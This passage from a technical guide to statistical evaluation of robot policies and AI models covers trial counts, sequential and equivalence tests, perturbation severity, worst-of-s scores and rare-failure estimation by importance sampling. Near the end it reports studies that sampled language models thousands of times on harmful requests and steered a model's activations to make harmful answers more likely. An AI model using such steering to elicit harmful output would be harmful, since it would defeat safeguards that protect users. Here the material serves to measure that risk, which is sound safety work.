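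Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers and found that they typically used 10 to 20 rollouts (complete runs of the robot) per condition. None gave confidence intervals or paired tests. In his own benchmark, a real robot moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. He ran about 35 rollouts for most combinations of policy and object, and the robot could move several items in each.

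For each policy and object, Arkhangelskiy estimated F(t), the share of items the robot places within t seconds. Items it drops out of reach count as never placed. A success rate with a 30-second limit is one point on this curve, F(30). The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole curves, using the largest vertical distance between them. He averaged this distance over the four objects.

He then drew random samples of different sizes from his data and counted how often each test gave a significant result. Comparing the curves detected a difference between GR00T N1.6 and ACT, a smaller policy, in at least 80 percent of samples with 25 rollouts per object, and between OpenPI π0.5 and ACT with 30. Comparing success rates within 30 or 60 seconds did not detect a difference that often for either pair. Within 30 seconds, GR00T placed 51 percent of items and ACT 44 percent. By the first formula above,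 detecting a difference of that size takes about 800 independent trials of each policy.

Neither method could distinguish OpenPI from GR00T. Comparing their curves using all the data gave P = 0.12. Arkhangelskiy predicts that about 45 rollouts per object would be enough to distinguish them, but this is probably optimistic. He drew his samples from the same rollouts he used to estimate the difference, so any part of that difference due to chance carries over into his prediction. The difference was significant in 63 percent of samples of 30 rollouts, but not in the larger full dataset. Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from a single experiment's observed result.

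*PhAIL* also reports that comparing curves needs about 30 times fewer rollouts than comparing success rates, but this overstates the saving. The figure relies on an estimate that a paired test of success rates needs 600 to 1,500 pairs to detect a 5-point difference, while the formula printed in the paper gives about 310 to 780. It also compares detecting a large difference with detecting a small one, because the curves in the benchmark were 12 to 18 points apart at their widest, averaged over objects. The samples drawn from the same data are better evidence that completion times help.

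A significant difference between curves does not show which policy is better. ACT was faster than a human operator in 13 percent of comparisons, OpenPI in 10 percent, and GR00T in 9.5 percent. But ACT averaged 101 seconds per item, with times capped at 240 seconds, while the other two averaged about 77. ACT had more very quick placements and more very slow ones, so the ranking depends on whether the user cares more about best-case or average speed.

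### Stopping early

An evaluator doesn't know the true difference in advance, so a fixed number of trials will usually be too many or too few. Running a few trials, testing for significance and adding more if the result is unclear raises the risk of a false alarm, because each test is another chance to find a difference that doesn't exist. With five equally spaced tests, each at the 5 percent level, the risk rises from 5 to about 14 percent.

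Sequential tests allow for repeated looks at the results. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP, which compares robot policies by their success rates. The evaluator first chooses a maximum number of trials and a total risk of a false alarm. STEP spreads that risk evenly over the trials, so with a maximum of 500 trials and a total risk of 5 percent, each trial can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the risk. Before the evaluation starts, a program calculates how likely each combination of successes would be if the policies were equally good. At each stage, it marks as many combinations as the accumulated risk allows. The evaluator stops when the results match a marked combination.

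The table compares STEP's results on real robots with the number of trials that the first formula gives for the same success rates:

| Comparison | Success rates (%) | Trials per policy with STEP | Trials by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, shorter or longer training | 56 and 92 | 19 to 23 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar or familiar objects | 28 and 80 | 8 to 13 | 10 |
| Carrot on a plate, more or less clutter | 59 and 68 | Undecided after 100 | 440 |
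| Carrot on a plate, Octo or OpenVLA policy | 68 and 76 | Undecided after 100 | 490 |

The ranges in the first two rows come from setting the maximum at 50, 200 or 500 trials. Setting a much higher maximum added only a few trials, so an evaluator can plan for a small difference and still stop early if the difference turns out to be large. In both comparisons, the researchers had run 50 trials of each policy, more than twice as many as STEP needed. For the two carrot comparisons, Snyder and colleagues estimate that the evaluator should allow for about 500 trials.

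When a test stops early, the success rates tend to exaggerate the difference, because a test is more likely to stop when chance has made the difference look larger than it is. An evaluator who needs an accurate estimate of the difference's size, and not only its direction, should run more trials.

### Partial credit

Sequential tests can need even fewer trials when each attempt receives a score for partial progress. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents a test called N-SCORE, which accepts any score between 0 and 1.

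N-SCORE works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of X = 1. After each pair of trials, with scores r₁ for the new policy and r₀ for the old one, the stake becomes

X × [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)].

ξ is the share of the stake to bet, a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the results of earlier trials. If the new policy is no better on average, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as the stake reaches 20 and conclude that the new policy is better, with at most a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If ξ were 0.5 and the new policy scored 0.4 higher every time, the stake would grow by 20 percent per pair and pass 20 after 17 pairs.

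The researchers applied N-SCORE to the trials in which Barreiros and colleagues compared fine-tuned and single-task policies on long tasks. In one simulated task with fruit, N-SCORE needed 10 trials of each policy when it used progress scores, while STEP needed 40 with success or failure alone. Over five simulated tasks, the original study used 2,000 trials, while STEP would have needed 1,280 and N-SCORE with progress scores 598. The savings were smaller on real robots, with 500 trials in the original study, 376 with STEP and 286 with N-SCORE. In an apple-cutting task, 50 trials of each policy were too few to reach a decision from success or failure alone, but 29 were enough with progress scores.

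Two of the ten tasks remained undecided whichever score the researchers used. Progress scores also measure something different from success rates. A policy that always completes five of six steps has a high average progress score but never finishes the task, so an evaluator who cares about finished tasks has to report both the progress score and the success rate. N-SCORE and STEP both assume that the trials are independent.

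### Testing for equality

Octo scored 68 percent and OpenVLA 76 percent, which was not a significant difference. Snyder and colleagues stress that this does not show the two are equal, since OpenVLA may well be better and 100 trials were too few to establish it. A nonsignificant result from an ordinary test can't distinguish a negligible difference from one that would take more trials to detect.

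An equivalence test can show that the difference between two models is too small to matter. The evaluator must choose in advance a margin, m, below which differences don't matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing it on the smallest effect of interest. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests. The first tests whether the data rule out a true difference of +m or more, and the second whether they rule out −m or less. If both are significant at the 5 percent level, the evaluator can call the models equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and +m, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*.

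The two robot policies tied at 190 successes in 200 trials each. If the trials were independent, the 90 percent interval for the difference in their success rates runs from about −3.6 to +3.6 percentage points. The policies therefore pass an equivalence test with a margin of 4 points but fail one with a margin of 3. Failing means that the evidence is inconclusive, not that the policies differ by more than 3 points.

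A difference can also be statistically significant and still too small to matter. Suppose two models score 95.0 and 94.5 percent in 100,000 trials each. An ordinary significance test gives a highly significant result, but the 90 percent interval for the difference runs from about 0.3 to 0.7 points. If only differences of 1 point or more matter, the models are equivalent.

*Replication of null results* (2024) calls the choice of margin the main challenge of the method. An evaluator who chooses it after seeing the results can make almost any pair of models "equivalent". Tomek and colleagues therefore advise researchers to state the margin prominently and justify it. Some fields have a standard margin. In drug testing, two versions of a medicine count as equivalent if the 90 percent interval for the ratio of their average measurements lies between 0.80 and 1.25. For a robot, the margin could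 be based on how many extra failures its owner can tolerate. If a warehouse robot handles 1,000 items a day and the owner can tolerate ten extra failures a day, the margin is 1 percentage point.

Small margins need many trials. If two models are truly equal and have a success rate of p, the number of trials of each for an 80 percent chance of demonstrating equivalence is

n ≈ 8.56 × 2p(1 − p) / m².

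When both models succeed 95 percent of the time, testing to a margin of 3 points takes about 900 trials of each model, and testing to a margin of 1 point takes about 8,100. If a perturbation lowers both success rates to 50 percent, the 3-point margin takes about 4,800 trials of each.

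## Choosing perturbations and their severity

An evaluator can use a sample-size formula to work out how many trials a condition needs, but the choice of conditions to test depends on where and how people will use the model.

### From intended use to a list of perturbations

Variation can enter through the input, the instruction, the sensors, the actions or the surroundings. An evaluator who considers each of these in turn is less likely to leave one out. For a warehouse robot that sorts parcels into bins, the list might begin like this:

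| Where variation enters | Possible perturbation | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Dented parcels | The address on the label |
| Instruction | A reworded request | The bin it refers to |
| Sensors | A smudged camera lens | The label is still legible |
| Actions | A gripper that closes less firmly | The gripper can still hold the parcel |
| Surroundings | Low sunlight, or a stray box on the floor | A clear path to the bin |

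The last column is necessary because a perturbation must leave the right answer unchanged and the goal within reach. If the smudge hides the address, the robot's failure isn't evidence of poor robustness. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a network that answers "9" is right. One way to check a perturbation for a robot is to have a person attempt the perturbed task using only the robot's camera images and controls.

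Such a list also shows what existing tests leave out. For example, the simulations in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* don't include worn motors or slippery objects.

A small change to a text can alter the right answer without anyone noticing. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests the robustness of models that write computer programs. Each prompt describes a function to write, and the researchers devised more than 30 ways to change the description, the function's name or some half-finished code. They allowed only changes that occur in ordinary programming and preserve the meaning. Before making random edits to a description, their software located the names of functions, variables and types and left them unchanged.

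Five people who knew Python then compared a sample of original and perturbed prompts. For 90 percent of the pairs, a majority judged that the meaning was exactly preserved. The other 10 percent show that even careful rules let some faulty perturbations through. In one example, automatic synonym replacement changed "string", the programmer's word for a piece of text, to "chain".

### Subgroups, shifted distributions and matched pairs

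D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test. One of them, stratified evaluation, scores each subgroup of an existing test set separately. It can find a weak subgroup but can't measure performance under conditions that the test set lacks.

In a shifted evaluation, the evaluator draws test cases from a different distribution and calculates a new average. The cases can be altered versions of the originals, as in ImageNet-C, or new ones collected differently, for example with another camera. This measures the overall change in performance but can hide changes in individual cases, as happened with the slightly rotated camera in RoboCasa-Shift.

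A contrastive evaluation compares a model's outputs on matched versions of the same case to show which answers a particular change affects. The model is at fault if its answer changes when it should stay the same, or stays the same when it should change, as when a robot's instruction names a different object. The method works only for changes that the evaluator can make to individual cases, so it cannot test how the output would differ if a patient had gone to a different hospital.

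*What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the matching matters even though it does not affect accuracy. A classifier's user acts only on answers given a probability of at least 80 percent. The classifier gets two photographs right, with probabilities of 90 and 60 percent. After a perturbation, it gets one right with a probability of 60 percent and the other wrong with 80 percent.

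Accuracy falls from 100 to 50 percent whichever photograph the classifier now gets wrong. If it still gets the first photograph right, the user merely stops acting on a correct answer. If it now gets the first photograph wrong, the user will act on an error where they would have acted on a correct answer before. You can't tell these cases apart from separate lists of results before and after the perturbation.

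Summary counts can only partly replace matched records. Wei and colleagues calculated the range of possible values for the share of images that stayed correct but fell below the threshold. Including the number of images in each class that were classified correctly both times narrowed this range by only 14 to 31 percent on average. Evaluators should therefore save the result for every case as well as the totals.

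### Severity curves

Between the ceiling, where every model succeeds, and the floor, where every model fails, the ranking of the models can change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, trained networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and then added random noise up to various limits. They report how often a correctly classified image stays correct. Multiplying this by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a network gets right both with and without noise:

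| Training | No noise (%) | Limit 0.03 (%) | Limit 0.08 (%) | Limit 0.10 (%) | Limit 0.12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 58.5 | 44.6 |
| With random noise | 94.2 | 93.3 | 85.6 | 77.5 | 66.4 |
| Adversarial | 83.8 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 79.5 |

Ordinary training and training with random noise score within a point of each other on clean images and under the weakest noise, but almost 22 points apart under the strongest. Adversarial training comes last at a limit of 0.03 and first at 0.10, so an evaluator who tested only one level could have ranked it either worst or best. The results don't include variation between training runs, so the exact points where the curves cross are uncertain.

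The same severity number can also mean very different levels of difficulty for different perturbations. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained generative networks, which produce images, to imitate several kinds of change to handwritten digits. A number δ limits how far each generative network can alter a digit. For 100 digits that a classifier had labelled correctly, a verification program then tried to prove that no alteration within the limit would change the classifier's answer. It succeeded for this many digits:

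| Perturbation | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Shear (slanting the digit) | 76 | 4 | 0 |

At δ = 0.5, scores under brightness changes are still close to the ceiling, while scores under scale and shear are at the floor. An evaluator should therefore choose severity levels separately for each perturbation. A small pilot with widely spaced levels can find the range where scores fall, and the main test can then use several levels across that range.

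Reporting the whole curve is best. If a single number is needed, one option is the severity at which success falls to 50 percent. In the noise experiment, the ordinary network reaches that point at a limit of about 0.11, by interpolation, while the other two networks are still above 50 percent at 0.12. This summary requires performance to fall steadily as severity rises, which it did not always do in LIBERO-MOR.

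### Does choosing informative severities bias the result?

In the Toyota study, Barreiros and colleagues tried to make their tasks hard enough for success rates of about 50 percent, so that comparisons between policies would be as informative as possible, but many rates ended up much higher or lower. To choose changes for the real robots, they first informally tried earlier experimental models under many kinds of change. They then chose changes that were easy to set up and avoided those that would make many starting arrangements fail.

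These choices are sensible for comparing policies, but they make the absolute success rates poor estimates of performance in use. Leaving out changes that defeat nearly every attempt inflates the rates, and making ordinary tasks harder lowers them. Barreiros and colleagues put more weight on the relative success rates because they could raise or lower the absolute ones just by changing the range of starting arrangements.

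The size of the gap between two policies also depends on the severity chosen. Suppose a robot encounters mild glare in 90 percent of its work, moderate glare in 9 percent and severe glare in 1 percent. Policies A and B both succeed in 98 percent of attempts under mild glare and 5 percent under severe glare. Under moderate glare, A succeeds in 70 percent and B in 50 percent. Moderate glare therefore separates them best, with a gap of 20 points. Weighted by how often each severity occurs, A succeeds in about 94.6 percent of its work and B in about 92.8 percent, a gap of 1.8 points. To estimate performance in use, the evaluator has to weight the results this way and include the severities that do not separate the policies.

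Choosing the severity after seeing the results introduces a different bias. Suppose two models each have a 50 percent chance of success on every trial, and each gets 100 independent trials at each of ten severities. The largest of the ten measured gaps between them will be 13 percentage points or more about half the time, and there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one gap will be significant at the 5 percent level. Reporting only the severity with the largest gap would therefore often present noise as a real difference.

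The remedy is to choose perturbations and severities using separate models or test cases, fix them, and then run new trials for the comparison. Barreiros and colleagues did this by using earlier models. This approach can still favour one training method if most of the pilot models come from it, because the evaluator will then keep the perturbations that method survives. D'Amour and colleagues give an extreme example of how the effect of a shift can depend on the model used to choose it. In their pair of random networks, a shift chosen to harm one barely affected the other. The pilot should therefore include models from every method in the comparison.

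### The average, the worst of s and the worst case

Once an evaluator has chosen a range of perturbations, there are several ways to summarise the results. For each input, let q be the probability that the model succeeds under a randomly chosen perturbation. Suppose the model always gives the same output for the same perturbed input. Then, averaging over inputs,

Average score = E[q]

Worst-of-s score = E[qˢ]

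Worst-case score = share of inputs for which no allowed perturbation causes a failure.

For the worst-of-s score, the evaluator draws s random perturbations of each input and counts a success only if the model handles all of them. Suppose model A handles 90 percent of the perturbations of every input, while model B handles all perturbations of 90 percent of inputs and none of the rest. Both have an average score of 90 percent. With s = 5, A scores 59 percent and B still scores 90 percent. If the model must handle every possible perturbation of an input, A scores zero, because every input has some perturbation that it fails on.

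The average is appropriate if each input will have one random perturbation in use. A worst-of-s score is suitable when a system has to work for several people who phrase the same request differently. The worst case matters most when someone is deliberately looking for a failure, or when a single failure would have serious consequences.

Wang and colleagues use the worst-of-s score for code. For each prompt and each kind of change, they generated five random versions, and a model passed only if its program worked for all of them. They also combined the kinds of change within each category, so a single failure anywhere in the category counted against the model. These are the results for CodeGen-16B-mono, a code model from 2022, on the programming problems of HumanEval:

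| What changed | Original prompts (%) | All perturbed versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Function names | 30.5 | 21.3 |
| Descriptions | 30.5 | 12.8 |
| Layout of half-finished code | 54.9 | 35.4 |
| Syntax of half-finished code | 54.9 | 15.9 |

The success rate on original prompts is higher in the last two rows because those prompts already contain half of a correct solution. Combining more kinds of change makes a test stricter, but this does not explain why syntax caused the largest proportional drop, since the syntax category contains six kinds of change and the description category contains ten.

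The researchers also varied s from 1 to 10 for this model. The measured drop grew with s and then began to level off, while the amount of testing rose in direct proportion to s. They recommend s = 5 as a compromise. A larger s made more difference for descriptions and syntax, which have more possible variants.

The formula helps explain the levelling off. An input with a q of 0.5 survives five random perturbations only 3 percent of the time, so s = 5 exposes nearly all such inputs. An input with a q of 0.99 survives five perturbations 95 percent of the time and ten 90 percent of the time. A flat curve therefore means that most of the very fragile inputs have already failed, but it does not rule out rare failures, and other methods are needed to find those. Because the score falls as s rises, two models' scores are comparable only if the evaluator used the same s for both.

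Faulty perturbations also lower a worst-of-s score more than an average score. With ten kinds of change to the description and five versions of each, a prompt can have up to 50 versions. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of altering the right answer, 64 percent of prompts would have at least one faulty version. A perfectly robust model could then have a worst-of-s score as low as 36 percent and an average of about 98 percent.

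### Worst cases by search and by proof

To find the worst case, an evaluator can search for a perturbation that causes a failure. The search may miss one that exists, so the result depends on how good the search is. Zhang and colleagues tested a network trained to do well on the most harmful of several random perturbations. It classified 41.8 percent of test images correctly under an attack with 10 steps, 33.5 percent under the same attack with 20 steps, and none under a different attack. An evaluator who used only the 10-step attack would have overestimated the network's robustness.

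A worst-case score can also hide a difference that matters. Under the strongest attacks, the ordinary network and the one trained with random noise both fall to about zero accuracy, while the adversarially trained network keeps 46.3 percent. Under strong random noise, however, the noise-trained network is almost 22 points more accurate than the ordinary one. The worst-case score doesn't show this advantage, which matters for a camera that will encounter random noise but no attacker.

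Unlike a search, verification can prove that no perturbation in the specified range changes the network's answer. A failure to find a proof doesn't show that the network is fragile, though, because the verification program may have run out of time. The true worst-case accuracy therefore lies between the share of test images with a proof and the share the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack.

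Wu and colleagues compared four ways of training a digit classifier. Besides ordinary and adversarial training, they used invariant risk minimisation, which favours features that predict the answer in every training environment, and model-based augmentation, which adds training images altered by a learned model of the perturbation. They measured average accuracy on slanted digits, then tried to verify 500 digits that each classifier had labelled correctly:

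| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on slanted digits (%) | Verified, δ = 0.05 (%) | Verified, δ = 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 62.4 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 97.8 | 78.7 | 91.4 | 37.0 |
| Adversarial | 97.0 | 79.5 | 91.0 | 73.8 |
| Model-based augmentation | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 86.6 |

Invariant risk minimisation and adversarial training score within a point of each other on clean digits, on slanted digits and in verification at the smaller limit. At the larger limit, their verified shares differ by almost 37 points. Ordinary training is 18 points behind invariant risk minimisation at the smaller limit but 25 points ahead at the larger one.

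Wu and colleagues conclude that average accuracy under a perturbation is not necessarily a good guide to robustness. With 500 digits per classifier, a gap of 37 points is too large to be explained by which digits happened to be chosen. But part of the gap could arise because one network is harder to verify than the other, and the results do not show how much the gap would vary with new training seeds. The proofs also cover only the slanted digits that the generative network can produce, which may differ from those that people write.

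### Choosing which cases to test physically

Photographing objects again or running a real robot takes much longer than altering an image in software. Wei and colleagues investigated whether the faster synthetic tests can identify the images that classifiers are most likely to get wrong in physical tests. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that earlier researchers had displayed on a screen or printed and then photographed again, under 54 screen conditions and 162 print conditions. They set half of the photographs aside for development and evaluated 44 classifiers on the other half.

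They applied nine kinds of synthetic corruption, each at two severities, to every photograph that a classifier had labelled correctly. For each photograph, they averaged the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class over the 18 corrupted versions, and they treated the photographs with the lowest averages as the riskiest. They then counted how many of the physical failures were among the riskiest 20 percent of photographs. A random 20 percent of the photographs would include about 20 percent of the failures.

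| Ranking method | Failures found, mild screen conditions (%) | Failures found, mild print conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over synthetic corruptions | 67 | 45 |
| Average over 18 changes of geometry and brightness | 60 | 37 |
| Classifier's confidence on the original | 58 | 36 |

Much of the benefit comes from information about the individual photograph. Under the mild conditions, the score ranked a photograph that failed as riskier than one that did not about 85 percent of the time for screens and 80 percent for prints. When the researchers gave each photograph the score of another from the same class, these figures fell to 55 and 58 percent, not far above the 50 percent that a random ranking would give.

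The method helps little in the hardest conditions. In the extreme print conditions, where average accuracy was below 20 percent, the ranking was almost random. Most photographs failed anyway, so there was little to gain from choosing among them.

The researchers first explored the method on the evaluation photographs, which could have made it look better than it is. The method's advantage over the classifier's confidence persisted when they swapped the two halves, but both halves come from the same collection. Nobody had yet checked whether the photographs taken from screens and prints still matched their original labels, so some apparent failures may be images in which the object is no longer recognisable.

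Testing the riskiest cases is a good way to find failures but a poor way to estimate how common they are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs would fail. If the riskiest 200 contain 67 of these, the failure rate among them is 33.5 percent, but the rate among all 1,000 is 10 percent. To correct for this, the evaluator can also test a random sample of the other 800. If 8 of 200 fail, that suggests about 32 failures among the 800, for an estimated total of 99, close to the true 100. Each model has its own list of risky cases, so an evaluator comparing two models should test both on the cases from both lists.

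### Training on the test's perturbations

A published set of perturbations is useful for training as well as testing. But if a developer trains on the same mix of perturbations that the test uses, the perturbed test becomes another nominal test. A high score then shows that the model has learned those perturbations, but gives no evidence about others.

Model-based augmentation, for example, raised accuracy on slanted digits from 71.6 to 96.5 percent, but its training data included slanted digits and the other three methods' data did not. This is good evidence that a developer who expects slanted digits should train on them, but not that the method would help with blur. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) likewise fine-tuned code models on perturbed data. It measured relative degradation, the share of its original success rate that a model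 loses under perturbation. A low value is evidence of general robustness only if the test uses kinds of perturbation that were not in the training data.

To guard against this, evaluators can hold out whole families of similar perturbations, such as noise, blur or weather. Holding out only some random seeds or severity levels is a weaker safeguard, because the model will still have seen the same kind of change during training.

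The noise experiments by Zhang and colleagues show how improvements can carry over to closely related perturbations. They trained networks with noise from one statistical distribution and tested them with noise from others. In uniform noise, every size of change within the limit is equally likely, while Gaussian and Laplace noise follow bell-shaped and sharply peaked curves. The table gives the share of initially correct images that stayed correct at a limit of 0.12:

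| Training | Uniform noise (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | Laplace noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1 | 30.6 | 29.8 |
| With uniform noise | 70.5 | 49.3 | 48.1 |
| With Gaussian noise | 85.3 | 70.5 | 69.4 |
| Adversarial | 94.9 | 91.5 | 91.3 |

Training with uniform noise raised the score by 23 points on uniform noise and by 18 or 19 points on the other two kinds of noise, so most of the improvement carried over. Training with Gaussian noise raised the score on uniform noise even more than training with uniform noise did. But all three kinds of noise change each pixel at random, so the results don't show whether any of these networks would do better on images taken in fog or with a rotated camera.

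A more demanding design leaves out one family at a time. With five families, the developer trains five models, each on four of them, and tests each model on the family left out of its training. The average of the five results estimates how well the training method handles an unfamiliar kind of change. This requires five times as much training, or more if the developer repeats each run with several seeds. Reserving one or two families for testing only needs less training.

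A reserved perturbation family loses its value as a test if the developer keeps using it to choose between models. Someone who trains 20 models and releases the one that does best under fog has selected for performance in fog, even if the training data contained no foggy images. The final comparison therefore needs a family that was not used in training or selection. After that comparison, the developer may want to train the released model on every family, since that will probably make it more robust. There will then be no unfamiliar family left to test it on, so the earlier models' results will be the best available evidence of how it will perform under new kinds of change.

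## Failures too rare for an ordinary test

Two training methods may both produce robots that almost always succeed, even under perturbation, and differ only in how often the robots fail badly. Suppose robot A drops a parcel once in 1,000 attempts and robot B once in 10,000. In a million attempts, A would drop about 1,000 parcels and B about 100, but a test of ordinary size will often show no difference between them.

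### What a record without failures rules out

A model that fails each trial with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all of n independent trials. In 1,000 trials, A has a 37 percent chance of a perfect record and B a 90 percent chance, so both are perfect about a third of the time.

If a model fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that the model fails less than about 3 times in 1,000. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

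Distinguishing A from B with 80 percent power takes about 10,600 trials of each, according to the sample-size formula. If their failure rates were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, it would take about 470,000 trials of each.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of a simulated humanoid, saved at intervals during training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never fallen over, so the test could not show which of those 36 was the most reliable.

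Language models can also tie on an ordinary test and differ when sampled many more times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave models 313 harmful requests. When each model gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of the requests and Qwen to 63.9 percent.

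Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter more as failures get rarer. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if the tested model never failed. An evaluator looking for rare failures therefore needs a scoring method with even fewer false alarms, or a person to check the flagged cases.

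### Importance sampling

An evaluator who uses importance sampling runs hard cases more often than they occur in use, then gives those results less weight to compensate. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in use and G(x) its probability in the test. G is called the proposal. If cᵢ is 1 when the model fails on case xᵢ and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ cᵢ P(xᵢ) / G(xᵢ).

Suppose a robot works on a wet floor in 1 percent of its runs. It falls in 5 percent of those runs and never falls on a dry floor, so its overall failure rate is 0.05 percent, and 1,000 ordinary runs will usually contain one fall or none. If the evaluator wets the floor for half of the 1,000 runs, the robot will fall about 25 times. Wet floors are 50 times as common in this test as in ordinary runs, so each fall is given a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the estimated overall failure rate is 25 × 0.02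 / 1,000, or 0.05 percent. Its standard error is about a fifth of the estimate. Ordinary testing would need about 51,000 runs to be as precise.

The evaluator has to know which cases are hard. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used a program to find them. They tested language models on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be changed, and took a majority vote over several answers to each problem. The errors clustered around particular values. In one problem about juggling, 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

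Their program first draws all values with equal probability. After each batch, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in the model's errors, and repeats this ten times. On one problem, the researchers estimated error rates of 0.025 percent for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On an ordinary test of 1,000 questions, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen would both answer every question correctly about 42 percent of the time.

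Kim and colleagues compared the number of questions needed for equally narrow confidence intervals, including the questions used to learn the proposal. Their best result was a 156-fold reduction. The median reduction was about 4.6-fold across the 17 combinations of model and problem that they report with the largest vote, and one combination showed no reduction. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the best sample sizes after seeing the results. They expect little benefit when a model's errors are spread widely instead of clustered.

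### Failures that the proposal misses

A poor proposal can give an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. Suppose the robot also falls in 1 of every 1,000 runs on a dry floor, which raises its true failure rate to about 0.15 percent. The evaluator doesn't know this and wets the floor for 99.9 percent of the test runs.

A test of 1,000 runs will then include only about one dry run. In 999 out of 1,000 such tests, the evaluator sees no fall on a dry floor and estimates a fall rate of about 0.05 percent, a third of the true rate. The 50 or so falls on wet floors make this estimate look reliable. In the one remaining test, a single fall on a dry floor has a weight of 0.99/0.001 = 990 and raises the estimate to about 99 percent. Over many tests the estimates average to the true rate, although each one is badly wrong.

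Kim and colleagues guard against extreme weights by drawing some cases from the ordinary distribution. If 10 percent of cases come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10. But 1,000 runs would then include only about 100 ordinary ones, too few to reveal a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs.

For generated text, the evaluator can use as the proposal an altered version of the model that produces the failure more often. Angell and colleagues, for example, add a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. Extreme weights are a particular danger with generated text because the weight of a text is the product of one probability ratio per token. If the original model gives each of 50 tokens 1.1 times the probability that the altered model does, the weight is about 117. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative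 Unalignment* that the weights in a sample can look stable even when the proposal almost never produces some kinds of failure.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with two proposal-based methods, prepared to estimate how often a small model would write a very toxic story. Their estimates were within 8 percent of the reference value. The researchers then lowered the threshold for toxicity and reused the same samples. At the lowest threshold, both methods underestimated the rate by about 60 percent, because their proposals concentrated on the most toxic stories.

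### Choosing cases with a failure predictor

Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions would make an agent fail. The fully trained humanoid agent fell only once in about 110,000 episodes, which left almost no failures to learn from, so they used records from earlier in its training, when it fell much more often. The network learned to use the starting position and the stage of training to estimate the probability of a fall.

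To find a failure, their program draws many starting conditions, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. The table gives the median number of episodes over five agents in each task:

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

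To estimate the failure rate, they used the predictor as a proposal for importance sampling. A starting condition with predicted failure probability f enters the test with probability √f, and the program later weights the results to correct for this. The square root is theoretically better than f itself because an agent does not fail every time, even from a difficult start. A start with a predicted risk of 4 percent is therefore 20 times as likely to enter the test as one with a risk of 0.01 percent, although its predicted risk is 400 times as high.

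Estimating the rate to within a factor of three, with 95 percent reliability, took 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000. These reductions of about 14-fold and 34-fold are much smaller than those for finding a single failure. In the comparison of 50 humanoids, the researchers also used the predictor to choose a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would select on average.

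The method relies on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its earlier versions. If late training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor may give it a low risk, and the estimate will probably be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the predictor and using the random result if it contains several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help when the new failure is too rare for random testing to find.

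### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Even a test with no failures can provide information about risk if the evaluator measures how close each case came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each query leads a model to produce a harmful output. They use the highest probabilities in a small set of queries to forecast the highest in a much larger set.

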